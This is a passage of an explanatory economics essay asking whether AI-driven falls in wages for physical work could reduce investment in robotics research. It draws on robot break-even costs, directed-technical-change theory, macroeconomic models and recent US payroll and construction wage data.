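# How falling wages could redirect AI and robotics research investment

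## The question and the economics behind it

How fast automation spreads depends on what machines can do and on what workers cost, since an employer who pays little for labour gains little by replacing it. Economic historians often use this idea to explain why countries industrialised differently. British labour, for example, was expensive compared with Continental labour and with British energy, so British firms had a reason to look for machines. Ryan Avent, who wrote *The Wealth of Humans*, applied the idea to the present and argued that low labour costs discourage investment in labour-saving technology. He says this helps explain how rapid technical progress can coexist with poor growth in pay and productivity.

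Artificial intelligence (AI) software is taking over computer work faster than robots are taking over manual work. If displaced office workers then look for jobs in warehouses, in kitchens and on building sites, pay there may fall. A robot that can do those jobs would then be worth less to employers, and so to whoever funds its development. On this reasoning, progress in AI could slow progress in robotics.

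### Cognitive and physical automation

Cognitive automation means machines, mostly software, doing work that a person can do entirely at a computer. Physical automation means machines, including robots, doing work that needs a body at a particular place. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, divide the whole economy in much this way. They count skilled work such as surgery, live courtroom advocacy and classroom teaching as physical, because somebody has to be in the room. As a rough guide to how much work is cognitive, they cite the 60% of workers who could telework at the height of the COVID-19 pandemic. That figure is probably too high, because many teachers also worked from home, and they also cite evidence that school districts with virtual lessons did markedly worse.

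Automation reaches office work first because the price of AI is falling much faster than the price of robots. Kording and Marinescu estimate that the price of AI for a given task it can do halves about every six months. The average price of an industrial robot, adjusted for inflation, fell from more than $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025. At its current pace, AI becomes five times cheaper in about fourteen months.

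### The conjecture

The argument that links AI to slower robotics has four steps:

1. AI takes over office work, displaced workers compete for physical jobs, and pay for physical work falls. Economists call this crowding.
2. Lower pay shrinks the saving that an employer makes by using a robot.
3. A smaller saving draws less money into robotics research.
4. With less research, capable robots arrive later than they otherwise would.

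People often add to this chain the claim that money leaving robotics goes into software and speeds up cognitive automation. That may happen, but investors who lose interest in robots might instead buy bonds or build houses. A shift to software is most plausible where the two fields draw on the same limited supply of engineers, computer chips and venture capital. Even then, extra money may add little to a field that is already well funded, and a delay to robots would not by itself show that anything else had accelerated.

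Pay for physical work will not necessarily fall. In Kording and Marinescu's baseline simulation, wages rise during the early stages of automation and fall only after most workers have been displaced from computer-based work. The AI Frontiers commentary *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) goes further, arguing that automation could benefit workers, provided that machines vastly outperform them. The effect of wages on research investment therefore depends on which of these paths an economy follows, and for how long.

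### The saving from a robot

The step from wages to savings rests on a subtraction:

**saving per hour = wage − machine cost per hour of equivalent human work**

The wage here means everything an employer pays for an hour of labour, including taxes and benefits. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) gives the saving from automating each task as *s* = *w* − *c*, where *w* is the wage and *c* is the machine cost. A machine's break-even wage is the wage at which this saving is zero.

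If a robot costs $30,000 a year, including upkeep, power and its purchase price spread over its life, and does work that would take a person 2,000 hours, its break-even wage is $15 an hour. An employer who pays $20 an hour saves $10,000 a year by using it. If the wage falls 10%, to $18, the saving falls 40%, to $6,000. At $15, the robot saves nothing. An employer who already owns one may still use it when wages are below $15, because the purchase price has already been spent and only the running costs matter. Cheap labour therefore reduces sales of new machines much more than the use of old ones.

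In practice employers do not all stop buying at a single wage, because some tasks are easy to automate and others need expensive rearrangement. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model of AI adoption, each further task is harder to automate than the last. A firm with a great many competitors automates a share of its tasks equal to *s*/*k*, up to all of them, where *s* is the saving and *k* measures how steeply the cost of integration rises. Below that maximum, halving the saving halves the automated share. They also restate a mechanism from earlier work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, in which automation displaces workers, which lowers wages and so discourages further automation in the same labour market. The conjecture about robots differs in that software displaces office workers, but the lower wages discourage automation in warehouses.

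The hourly cost of a machine is much harder to estimate than the wage. Published figures vary widely, as in Navin Chaddha and Minevich's *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?* (2026). Much of the variation comes from what each estimate includes. *Robôs industriais podem custar de US$ 2 a US$ 40 por hora* (Jornal 24 Horas, 2026) attributes the $2 figure to the consultancy Roland Berger. That figure covers energy, software, connectivity and scheduled maintenance, but not buying or renting the robot. JPMorgan puts the cost at $10 to $12, and early industrial use can exceed $35.

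Hours of use matter as much. Agility Robotics, an American company, makes a humanoid warehouse robot called Digit. 虎嗅网's *人形机器人公布价格与工时，但经济账尚未落定* (2026) reported from the company's filing for a stock-market listing that a Digit costs about $200,000, plus $20,000 to deploy and $36,000 a year for software and maintenance, or $400,000 over five years. Agility assumes that the robot works about 120 hours a week, or some 31,000 hours in all. Dividing the cost by those hours gives a break-even wage of about $13 an hour, far below the $30.50 that the company assumes for a worker. With a single 40-hour shift each week, the robot works only 10,400 hours over five years and the break-even wage rises to about $38, so it loses money. Rojas (2026), in *A warehouse robot's sticker price promises $2 an hour of labor*, used a public filing to reach an even higher single-shift figure, near $51. Agility's 31,000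 hours come from a planning model, not a customer's site, so the $13 figure is closer to a target than a measurement.

A robot may also do less work in an hour than a person does. 虎嗅网 describes a robot from the Chinese company Robotera that handled about 100 items an hour when it started in a real logistics centre and needed half a year of adjustment to reach 1,200, the pace of a skilled worker. At a twelfth of a person's speed, a machine that costs $13 an hour to run costs $156 for each hour of human work it replaces. Making the robot faster therefore lowers the break-even wage, as cheaper motors do. Research can in this way offset the effect of falling wages on robots' competitiveness, and losing research funding would worsen that effect.

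### Invention and adoption

Adoption is a firm's decision to use a machine that already exists, while invention is the creation of a new machine or method. A warehouse owner who declines to buy a Digit robot at today's wages is deciding about adoption. The conjecture is about invention, specifically whether a robot maker or an investor decides to fund research on machines that nobody can buy yet.

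*Induced Automation Innovation* (Hémous, Olsen and colleagues, 2024) explains how firms' decisions to automate affect inventors' decisions to do research. The largest inventors of automation equipment sell it to firms in many countries. When less educated workers become more expensive in those countries, more firms want machines to replace them, so the inventors have a larger market and do more research. A fall in pay should have the opposite effect. The inventor's market depends on the saving per hour multiplied by the number of hours the machine can take over. Crowding makes physical workers cheaper, which reduces the saving, but also more numerous, which increases the hours. Which effect is larger is a central question in directed technical change, the theory that profit decides which kinds of technology people invent.

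Investment in research also depends on expected wages. A robot whose design starts now will compete with workers at the wages paid while it is on sale, so an investor who expects pay for physical work to fall has reason to hold back before it does. Hémous and colleagues point out that a shock to adoption dies out once every firm has taken up the technology, while a shock to invention can build on itself because new inventions draw on earlier ones. A lost year of robotics research could therefore slow later research too.

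Economists measure such responses with an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that goes with a 1% change in another. *Minimum Wages and the Rise of the Robots* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, found that a 10% higher minimum wage raised robot adoption in American manufacturing by about 8% relative to its average, an elasticity of roughly 0.8. Hémous and colleagues measured invention rather than adoption, so their higher estimate doesn't conflict with this one. They found that a 1% rise in the pay of less educated workers led to 2% to 5% more patents on automation machinery, an elasticity of 2 to 5.

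### All wages or relative wages

"Wages fall" can mean that everyone's pay falls together or that one group's pay falls relative to another's. Models of AI treat this differently. Kording and Marinescu let workers move freely between computer-based and physical work, so both kinds of work pay the same wage, which rises or falls for everyone. In *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026), AI can lower the pay of cognitive workers relative to that of manual workers, until some cognitive workers prefer manual jobs. A warehouse worker might then earn less than before but more relative to an accountant.

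The difference matters because a machine's cost includes the wages of the highly paid people who program, install and repair it. Suppose technicians and engineers, whose pay moves with office pay, account for $5 of the robot's $15 break-even wage, and hardware and power, whose prices don't change, account for the other $10. Physical work initially pays $20 an hour and office work $40.

| Change in pay | Physical wage | Office wage | Office ÷ physical | Machine cost | Saving per hour |
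|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20 | $40 | 2.0 | $15.00 | $5.00 |
| Physical pay falls 10% | $18 | $40 | 2.2 | $15.00 | $3.00 |
| All pay falls 10% | $18 | $36 | 2.0 | $14.50 | $3.50 |
| Physical falls 10%, office 25% | $18 | $30 | 1.7 | $13.75 | $4.25 |
| Physical falls 10%, office 50% | $18 | $20 | 1.1 | $12.50 | $5.50 |

The physical wage is $18 in every case except the starting one, but the saving ranges from $3.00 to $5.50. If office pay falls far enough, the robot becomes a better purchase than it was before any wages fell.

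The patent evidence supports the same conclusion. Hémous and colleagues found that automation patents fall when the skill premium (the pay of highly educated workers divided by the pay of less educated workers) rises. In their estimates that allow for differences in labour productivity, a 1% rise in the pay of workers without a high-school diploma goes with 2.7% more automation patents, and a 1% rise in the pay of college graduates goes with 2.6% fewer. A 1% fall in both would leave patenting almost unchanged. A 1% fall for the less educated and a 3% fall for graduates, which is closer to what AI in the office might bring, would imply about 5% more automation patents, the opposite of what the conjecture predicts. Education is an imperfect measure of the kind of work people do, though, since surgeons are graduates with physical jobs and many call-centre staff have no degree.

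### The puzzle of falling office pay

Lower wages reduce the incentive to develop software as well as robots. A bookkeeping program saves a firm the bookkeeper's pay minus the cost of the program, so the reward for writing it shrinks when that pay falls. Office pay should also fall first, because AI displaces office workers directly and affects physical workers only when displaced office workers compete for their jobs. If low wages discourage automation, why wouldn't they discourage cognitive automation sooner and more strongly than physical automation?

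One possible answer is the cost of the machine. A program that costs a few cents an hour keeps most of its saving even after a steep fall in pay, while a robot near its break-even wage does not. Another possible answer is that companies fund AI research for reasons that have little to do with office wages, such as products that no employee could have supplied at any price. But if wages hardly matter to the people who fund software, they may hardly matter to the people who fund robots, and then the chain fails at its third step. The conjecture therefore requires a reason why falling wages would affect robotics that does not apply equally to software.

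There is little direct evidence about software. The patents that Hémous and colleagues counted cover machinery such as machine tools, handling equipment and textile machines, and they date from 1997 to 2011, before the current kind of AI existed. AlphaGalileo's *Rising Wages Drive Innovation in Automation Technology*, a press summary of the study, says the researchers want further research on how the pay of highly skilled workers affects the development of newer automation technologies, including AI.

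## How automating office work changes pay for physical work

When AI takes over office work, displaced workers compete for physical jobs, which pushes pay for those jobs down. But cheaper design, planning and administration also make it profitable to build, ship and repair more, which raises demand for physical workers and pushes their pay up. The conjecture about robots holds only if the first effect is larger.

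### A model with two kinds of work

Kording and Marinescu put both effects into one model. A physical sector uses workers and equipment, such as trucks and buildings, to produce physical output, *P*. An intelligence sector uses workers and AI to produce what people can make at a computer, *I*. Together they produce the economy's total output, *Y*:

**Y = [τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ)**

The sign ^ means "to the power of". The number τ is the weight of physical output, 0.2 in the baseline, and ρ determines how easily one kind of output can replace the other. Economists call this a constant-elasticity production function because the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), is the same whatever the mix of *P* and *I*. In the baseline, ρ is −0.67 and the elasticity is 0.6. If intelligence output becomes 10% cheaper relative to physical output, the ratio of intelligence output to physical output used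 in the economy rises by only about 6%.

An elasticity below 1 means that the two kinds of output are complements, so having more of one makes the other more valuable. Better recipes, for example, are of limited use without enough cooks. With physical output fixed, extra intelligence adds less and less to total output, which Kording and Marinescu call intelligence saturation. Nobody has measured the elasticity between the two sectors directly. Kording and Marinescu took the figure of 0.6 from estimates of how easily American manufacturers substitute equipment for labour.

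Each sector has a similar formula of its own:

**P = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)**

**I = [a^(1−s) × A^s + (1 − a)^(1−s) × N^s]^(θ/s)**

In the first, *K* is physical equipment, *L* is the number of physical workers and α is the weight of equipment, 0.7 in the baseline. In the second, *A* is AI capital (computing power adjusted for how efficiently software uses it), *N* is the number of people working at computers and *a* is the share of computer tasks that AI performs. Setting *s* to 0.55 makes computer tasks fairly easy to substitute for one another, and setting θ to 0.94 makes returns diminish slightly as the sector grows.

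Automation means an increase in *a*. As AI takes over tasks, people working at computers have fewer tasks to share, so each extra person adds less. Some of them move to physical jobs, until one more worker adds the same value in either sector.

### When the productivity gain outweighs crowding

With the baseline settings, and with the stocks of equipment and AI held fixed, the wage follows a simple rule:

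**wage is proportional to (Y ÷ β)^(1 − ρ)**

Here β is the share of all workers who have physical jobs. Pay for physical work rises if automation increases output by a larger percentage than it increases the physical workforce, and falls if the percentage is smaller. The exponent of about 1.67 magnifies the difference. If output rises 20% and the physical share of employment goes from 30% to 33%, the wage rises about 16%. If the share goes to 45% instead, the wage falls about 31%.

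Solving the equations with the paper's baseline values gives the following path, on which output and the wage both start at 100.

| Computer tasks done by AI | Workers in physical jobs | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18% | 100 | 100 |
| 14% | 48% | 311 | 131 |
| 30% | 60% | 394 | 133 |
| 50% | 71% | 464 | 131 |
| 90% | 93% | 560 | 116 |
| 100% | 100% | 578 | 107 |

In the model, the wage for physical work peaks when AI does about 30% of computer tasks. It then falls by about a fifth, ending slightly above its starting level. The first steps of automation raise output a lot because the model starts with a large stock of AI capital, which sits idle until there are tasks for it to do. Later steps add less output while workers keep moving into physical work, so the extra workers push the wage down more than the extra output raises it.

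Kording and Marinescu suggest, very roughly, that computers had taken over 14% of intelligence tasks by 2018, judging by the decline of routine office jobs. At that point on this path, an economy has already had nearly all of its wage gain, and full automation would then cut pay by about 18%.

The rise and fall in wages, however, depends partly on the model's assumptions. Economists cannot measure τ and α well, so Kording and Marinescu chose values that would illustrate a hump. If τ is 0.35 instead of 0.2, wages keep rising until automation is complete. If the elasticity between the sectors is 0.9 instead of 0.6, wages end far below where they started. Doubling the stock of physical equipment raises the peak because each worker who moves into a physical job has more equipment to use.

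### If AI capital keeps growing

In the path above, the amount of AI stays fixed as AI takes over more tasks. Kording and Marinescu also simulate an economy in which AI capital grows while AI goes from doing no computer tasks to doing all of them in five years. If AI capital doubles every six months, growing about a thousandfold over the five years, wages rise throughout and level off some time after automation is complete. With the baseline values, they level off at about seven times the starting wage. If AI capital doubles only every two years, wages rise more slowly but do not fall.

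In the simulations with growing AI, wages fall only when AI grows slowly and physical output and intelligence output are substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 1.33. Customers in such an economy readily accept a video consultation instead of a visit, or an online course instead of a classroom. Physical work is then no longer the bottleneck, and workers who move into it find less demand for what they do. Wages fall before automation is complete and recover slowly afterwards.

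The fast-growth case seems closer to current conditions, since AI prices are falling at about that pace, so even constant spending buys more and more AI. If so, the model gives the conjecture little support unless people start replacing physical goods and services with digital ones on a large scale.

The model leaves out some reasons why pay for physical work might still fall. All its workers are identical and switch jobs freely, so it cannot show warehouse pay falling while engineers' pay rises. Kording and Marinescu note that laid-off workers can lose a lot of income for years even if average wages rise. They also assume that robots cannot profitably replace people in physical work, so the model cannot show how lower wages would affect automation there.

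### A race between automation and investment

When office workers move into physical jobs, pay can fall because more people share the same amount of equipment. Fifty builders sharing ten drills produce less than fifty builders with a drill each. Pay need not fall if firms buy equipment fast enough to keep up with the new workers.

Korinek and Suh study this race in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do every task a person can.) They rank tasks by the computing power a machine needs to perform them. Machines can do the tasks below a threshold that rises over time, and only people can do the rest. While plenty of tasks still need people, labour is scarce and earns more than capital does. Once too few of those tasks are left, some people have to do tasks that machines do equally well, and wages fall to what a machine would earn.

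That point comes when the automated share of tasks reaches *K*/(*K* + *L*), where *K* is the stock of capital and *L* is the amount of labour. With Korinek and Suh's starting values of 4.6 and 1, the threshold is 82%. Doubling the capital stock raises it to 90%. Investment therefore gives workers more time before automation reaches the threshold.

If some tasks always remain for people, the long-run result depends on how quickly the remaining share shrinks. In Korinek and Suh's formulas, with the values they use in their simulations:

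- If the share of tasks left to people shrinks by less than 9% a year, faster automation means faster wage growth. A rate of 1% gives wage growth of 2%.
- Between 9% and 18% a year, wages still grow, but faster automation slows them down because investment cannot keep up. A rate of 12% gives wage growth of 12%, and a rate of 15% gives 6%.
- Above 18% a year, wages collapse to the return on capital and stay there.

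These thresholds come from an economy that can grow by 18% a year in the long run, many times faster than any rich country grows now. With slower investment, wages would collapse at a much lower rate of automation.

In one of their simulations, which closely resembles the conjecture, AI automates a large share of tasks within a few years, for example by taking over cognitive jobs, but a long tail of harder tasks remains. Wages collapse at first, as they do when AI automates everything. But the economy keeps accumulating capital, and around the ninth year labour becomes scarce again and wages start to grow. Pay for physical work could therefore fall steeply but only temporarily, and the fall would matter less to an investor whose robot will not go on sale for ten years.

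Wages are less certain to recover if something other than labour is in short supply. Korinek and Suh add a fixed resource to their model, such as land or minerals, that earns 10% of income. Investment then has diminishing returns. In their model, wages peak after about ten years even if automation is gradual, and labour stops being scarce after about twenty-five.

### Pay and labour's share of income

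The average hourly wage equals output per hour multiplied by the labour share, the fraction of national income that goes to workers. Many economists worry that AI could reduce this share, but pay can still rise if output per hour grows enough. For example, if an hour of work produces $100 and workers receive 60%, they earn $60. If automation raises output to $110 and cuts their share to 57%, they earn $62.70.

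*Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) examines which labour share would make wages highest. Autor and Kausik prove that in a competitive economy where doubling all inputs doubles output, this share depends only on capital per worker. They fit a constant-elasticity production function to data from the United States and eleven other rich countries. In all twelve, they estimate that labour's share is above the wage-maximising level, so further automation should raise average pay. For the United States, a 1% fall in the labour share goes with a wage increase of about 2.4%. The American labour share fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019. They attribute about 16% of US real wage growth from 1954 to 2019 to the decline in labour's share over that period.

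Autor and Kausik's theorem is more secure than their estimates. Their formula for the wage effect includes the logarithm of capital per hour of work, which depends on the unit of measurement. Counting capital in thousands of dollars instead of dollars would change the result and might reverse its sign. They also point out that a falling labour share lowers wages if it comes from companies' market power rather than from better technology, and that average wages can rise while pay in some sectors falls. Those sectors could include warehouse and kitchen work, the work whose pay matters for investment in robots.

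### Manual workers with AI instructions

AI could also raise pay for physical work by making manual workers more productive. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, expect a period in which AI can do nearly all cognitive work but robots are not yet good enough to replace people. Manual workers might wear cameras and microphones so that AI could watch their work and tell them how to do it better. AI could also reorganise whole factories and coordinate large projects.

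Davidson and Hadshar estimate the possible gain by comparing average workers and firms with the best ones. Better individual work might double output, better-run organisations might triple it, and former office workers moving into manual jobs might double it again. Multiplying these gains and rounding gives about ten times today's physical output. They call their paper a rough research note. Their estimate assumes that instructions can give ordinary workers most of the best workers' advantage.

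In a footnote, they write that physical pay might rise, but that this is less clear if the supply of physical workers increases a lot. The last of their three factors is the crowding that the conjecture describes. Without this crowding, output per worker rises about sixfold, which helps workers only if customers want far more physical goods and services when these become cheaper. If people wanted only a little more building work, for example, a sixfold gain would leave many builders without jobs.

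Even if pay did rise, robots might become less attractive to employers. Suppose a warehouse worker earns $20 an hour and packs 100 parcels an hour, and AI instructions raise output to 300 parcels and pay to $30. Packing 100 parcels then costs $10 in wages instead of $20. A robot would have to do the same work for less than $10 to save the employer money, which would be harder unless the same AI also made the robot faster.

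### Which workers AI has affected so far

The theories make different predictions about pay for physical work, but in all of them crowding can lower it only if fewer people work in offices and a larger share of workers have physical jobs. In Kording and Marinescu's model, automation cannot reduce wages unless that share rises.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use records from the American payroll company ADP to provide the most detailed current evidence on office jobs. Their main sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees at the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They sort occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could do or speed up, and compare employment across the groups since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

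They find no sign of widespread job losses. Employment in the sample rose about 6%, and even in the most exposed fifth of occupations it rose about 4%. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew about 10% in the other three. Employment of young people in exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with their employment in less exposed jobs. The gap was 15% in data to July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap.

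Firms have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they already employed. Since 2022, young people in jobs highly exposed to AI have become less likely to quit or be dismissed, by at least as much as those in the least exposed jobs. Employment has fallen mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, and is flat or rising where they mostly use it to help with their own work.

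It is unclear how much of this AI caused. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrinks from 18 percentage points to 9. This could mean that something else hurt young graduates, such as disrupted education during the pandemic, or that AI is best at what people learn in college. Exposed occupations also boomed in 2020 and were already declining relative to other occupations before ChatGPT. From 2022 to 2024, the gap was only about 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, compared with 13 in the payroll records.

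Pay has changed much less than employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find little difference in base pay between exposed and unexposed occupations. Among people who stayed with the same employer, real pay grew somewhat more slowly in exposed jobs. Employers may be reluctant to cut salaries, and base pay leaves out bonuses, commissions and shares, which matter most in well-paid office jobs. So far, office pay has not had the kind of large fall that would push experienced workers to look for physical work.

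### Where displaced workers go

The payroll records give a first indication of whether young people are turning to physical work. In November 2022, about 57% of the jobs held by people aged 22 to 25 were in the two most exposed groups of occupations. Employment in those groups then fell, which by itself would have reduced the age group's total employment by about 6%. Growth in less exposed occupations offset most of that loss, so the total fell by 1.9%.

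That pattern is consistent with young people taking physical jobs when they cannot find office work. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that the rate at which workers switch between more and less exposed occupations barely changed. If crowding is happening at all, it probably comes from people choosing a different first job rather than from office workers changing careers. Low exposure to AI is also an imperfect sign of physical work. Therapists and lawyers have fairly low exposure although they can work remotely, while receptionists and bank tellers have fairly high exposure although they usually cannot.

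Career changes may stay rare because AI affects many similar jobs at once. Fan (2025), in *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies*, measures how similar occupations are in the cognitive, manual and interpersonal skills they require. An accountant whose job disappears could most easily become an analyst or an administrator, but AI threatens those jobs too, and the jobs least exposed to AI require skills the accountant lacks. Fan estimates that workers recover only about 20% of their wage losses by changing occupation. In a simulation where AI spreads quickly and matches the reach of earlier automation by 2030, they recover about a third.

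If Fan is right, office workers bear most of the loss and physical workers are partly protected. Office pay would fall relative to physical pay, making robots cheaper to design and install without greatly reducing the saving from using them. This weakens the conjecture. However, Fan's estimates rely on how workers responded to earlier automation, which mainly displaced manual workers. Moving from an office to a warehouse may be easier than moving the other way, because many warehouse jobs need little training. Office workers who move lose the value of their past experience but can start at once.

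AI may also move office work, such as answering customer calls, to other countries rather than eliminate it. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, argues in Fortune (2026) that employers can hire abroad more easily when software handles language differences. An early AI translation tool on eBay raised international exports by 17.5%. An American call-centre worker can therefore lose a job to someone abroad who uses AI, and the pressure on pay for physical work would then appear in the United States but not in the country that gained the job.

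Across the economy as a whole, the evidence is against a shift into physical work. Kording and Marinescu cite research by Hampole and colleagues, who found that AI reduced demand for exposed jobs but helped the firms that used it to grow. Firms that did not use AI grew less. They employ many of the people in less exposed jobs, such as food preparation, and those jobs' share of employment fell. In Kording and Marinescu's model, that combination should raise wages.

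### Pay in physical jobs

Construction pay is still growing. According to FRED's *Average Hourly Earnings of All Employees, Construction (CES2000000003)* (2026), a series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, hourly earnings in September 2026 were 4.2% higher than a year before, without adjusting for inflation. In July they were $41.46. AGC (2025), the trade association of American general contractors, reported that pay for construction workers below supervisor level rose 4.3% in the year to November 2025, compared with 3.9% for the whole private sector.

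Construction workers' pay advantage over the private-sector average has also grown, from 18.6% in January 2025 to 19.7% in January 2026, according to AGC's *Construction Employment, Average Hourly Earnings, and Unemployment, 2022-2025* (2026). If displaced office workers were crowding into construction, this advantage should shrink. In the same data, however, unemployment among construction workers rose from 6.5% to 6.9% over that year, twice the increase in the overall rate, which is weak evidence of such crowding.

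Construction is an imperfect test because AI itself creates construction work. Contractor's *Construction Adds 28,000 Jobs in November as Nonresidential Work Leads Gains* reports that Anirban Basu, chief economist of the trade association Associated Builders and Contractors, attributes part of the recent job growth to data centres and their need for electricians. That demand could hide a growing supply of workers. When the building boom ends, pay could weaken even if the number of displaced office workers stays the same.

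Many skilled trades also need years of training, which keeps newcomers out, so crowding should appear first in jobs that people can start within days. Median pay in 2024 was $29.53 an hour for electricians and $22.63 for construction labourers, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. A widening gap between the two would be a better sign of crowding than a change in average construction pay.

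The payroll study covers a wider range of physical work. If crowding were pushing down pay in warehouses and kitchens, starting pay for young people should have grown more slowly in the occupations least exposed to AI than in offices. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no clear relationship between exposure and young workers' starting pay. However, their sample underrepresents restaurants, shops and small firms, which are among the places newcomers would be most likely to find work.

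The labour share is little help in settling this question. Its decline in the United States began long before current AI, and the figures that Autor and Kausik use end in 2019. A further fall would be consistent with automation raising capital owners' income, but it would not show how office and physical workers fared separately.

American pay data up to autumn 2026 therefore show no sign of workers crowding into physical jobs. AI seems to have reduced hiring of young people for some office jobs, but few office workers have moved to physical jobs as a result, and construction pay has grown faster than average. The conjecture's first step is still a forecast. If it starts to come true, the earliest sign will probably be weak starting pay in jobs that need little training, combined with a growing share of young people in those jobs.

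## When scarce labour encourages invention and when it discourages it

If office workers crowded into physical jobs and pay there fell, robotics would slow only if inventors responded by doing less research on robots. The British economist John Hicks gave the classic reason to expect this in *The Theory of Wages* (1932), arguing that a change in the relative prices of inputs is "itself a spur to invention" and that the resulting inventions economise on whichever input has become more expensive. Labour-saving inventions should therefore become more common when wages rise and less common when they fall.

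Hicks distinguished induced inventions, which result from a change in prices, from autonomous inventions, which do not. Wages can therefore explain only some inventions. For example, if researchers improve computer vision for reasons unrelated to warehouse wages and robots benefit, the improvement is autonomous with respect to those wages, and low warehouse pay would not have prevented it.

### Salter's objection

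The Australian economist W. E. G. Salter objected in *Productivity and Technical Change* (1960) that firms want to cut any cost, not labour costs in particular, since a dollar saved on electricity is worth as much as a dollar saved on wages. Rising wages give firms a reason to adopt labour-saving methods they already know, but don't explain why researchers would look for new ways to save labour rather than energy or materials.

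To answer Salter, a theory has to specify what researchers could discover and how much each discovery would cost. Suppose a factory spends $60 on labour and $40 on machinery per unit, and a month of research could cut its use of either by 10%. Cutting labour would save $6 a unit, and cutting machinery would save $4. If wages rise by half, cutting labour would save $9, while cutting machinery would still save $4. A dollar saved on labour is still worth the same as a dollar saved on machinery, as Salter said, but a month of research now saves more dollars if it goes into reducing labour use.

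Charles Kennedy made this idea precise in 1964. As Acemoglu (2001), in *Factor Prices and Technical Change*, explains, Kennedy assumed that firms face a trade-off between raising the productivity of labour and raising the productivity of capital. They choose the combination that makes costs fall fastest:

**rate of cost reduction = s × g + (1 − s) × h**

If labour accounts for 60% of costs, one extra percentage point of growth in labour's productivity reduces costs as much as 1.5 extra points of growth in capital's productivity. At 50%, an extra point of either has the same effect. The direction of research therefore depends on labour's share of costs rather than on the wage itself. A wage rise increases that share only if firms cannot easily replace workers with existing machines. If they can, they cut so many jobs that the share falls, and research shifts towards saving capital.

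In *The Simple Microeconomics of Induced Innovation*, research on saving each input has diminishing returns, so an innovator spreads a budget over several kinds of research instead of putting it all into the most promising one. A change in input prices changes how the innovator divides the budget.

Kennedy's theory did not explain who pays for the research. In a perfectly competitive economy where doubling labour and capital doubles output, wages and payments to the owners of capital use up all of a firm's revenue, so nothing is left to reward an inventor. Economists had no good solution until around 1990, when they began to model inventors as sellers with market power, who charge more for a machine than it costs to make.

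### The price effect and the market-size effect

Acemoglu (2002), in *Directed Technical Change*, uses inventors of this kind to explain which technologies people develop. The theory applies to any two inputs, such as skilled and unskilled workers or labour and capital. For physical and office workers, it works as follows:

1. Physical workers and office workers make different products, and each group uses its own tools. A tool makes the people who use it more productive.
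2. Firms rent more tools when the product sells for more, and when they employ more people who can use the tools.
3. The inventor of each tool collects a profit on every unit rented.
4. Researchers move towards the kind of tool that offers more profit for the same research effort, until both kinds offer the same.

The profit from a new tool for physical workers, divided by the profit from a new tool for office workers, is:

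**relative profit = (P ÷ O)^(1/β) × (L ÷ M)**

*P* and *O* are the prices of physical and office output, *L* and *M* are the numbers of physical and office workers, and β is the share of each sector's revenue that goes to workers. The price term is the price effect, which draws research towards whatever is scarce and expensive. The worker term is the market-size effect, which draws research towards whatever is abundant, because more people can use each tool.

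When more people do physical work, inventors of tools for that work gain customers (the market-size effect), but physical output becomes cheaper, so each customer will pay less for a tool (the price effect). Which effect is stronger depends on the elasticity of substitution between physical and office workers, σ. The market-size effect is stronger if σ is above 1, and the price effect is stronger if it is below 1. As long as the tools stay the same, a 1% rise in the number of physical workers per office worker lowers physical workers' pay relative to office workers' by 1/σ per cent.

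The equations in Acemoglu's 2001 paper also imply that the profit from a tool is proportional to the total wage bill of the workers who use it, divided by the number of different tools they have. If the number of people doing physical work doubles, their wage bill, and so the profit from inventing tools for them, rises if their pay falls by less than half and shrinks if it falls by more.

The table shows what happens when the number of physical workers per office worker doubles, for one elasticity below the threshold and one above it. Every figure compares physical work with office work, and 1.00 means no change. The calculation assumes that past research on either kind of tool helps future research on both equally.

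| Physical relative to office | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of workers | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Pay, before new tools arrive | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| Profit from a new tool, before new tools arrive | 0.50 | 1.26 |
| Range of tools, in the long run | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| Pay, in the long run | 0.35 | 0.71 |

With an elasticity of 1.5, inventors develop more tools for physical workers, and with an elasticity of 0.5 they develop fewer. In both cases, the change in technology reverses part of the fall in physical workers' relative pay. At 1.5, better tools make physical workers more valuable. At 0.5, customers want little extra physical output, so better tools would mainly lower its price, and developing fewer of them keeps that price higher.

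Under the same assumption about past research, an elasticity above 2 leaves physical workers with higher relative pay than before their numbers grew. Acemoglu uses this possibility to explain the pay of American college graduates. Their numbers grew rapidly in the 1970s, and their pay advantage shrank at first but rose sharply in the 1980s, perhaps because inventors had responded with technology that suited graduates.

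Kording and Marinescu's baseline elasticity of 0.6 is between physical and intelligence output. With β at one half, Acemoglu's formula converts this to an elasticity between workers of 0.8, just below the threshold. Doubling the number of physical workers per office worker would then reduce the relative profit from physical tools by 16%. But AI also gives office workers better tools, which makes office output cheap and physical output relatively expensive. If AI doubled the range of office tools, this price effect would raise the relative profit from physical tools by about 140%, far more than the 16% reduction from crowding. The same price effect is why crowding discourages research.

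### Tools and robots when workers are cheap

The tools in Acemoglu's 2002 theory need workers to use them, as a powered exoskeleton for a warehouse worker does. A robot that does the worker's job is not a tool of this kind. Crowding affects the markets for exoskeletons and robots differently.

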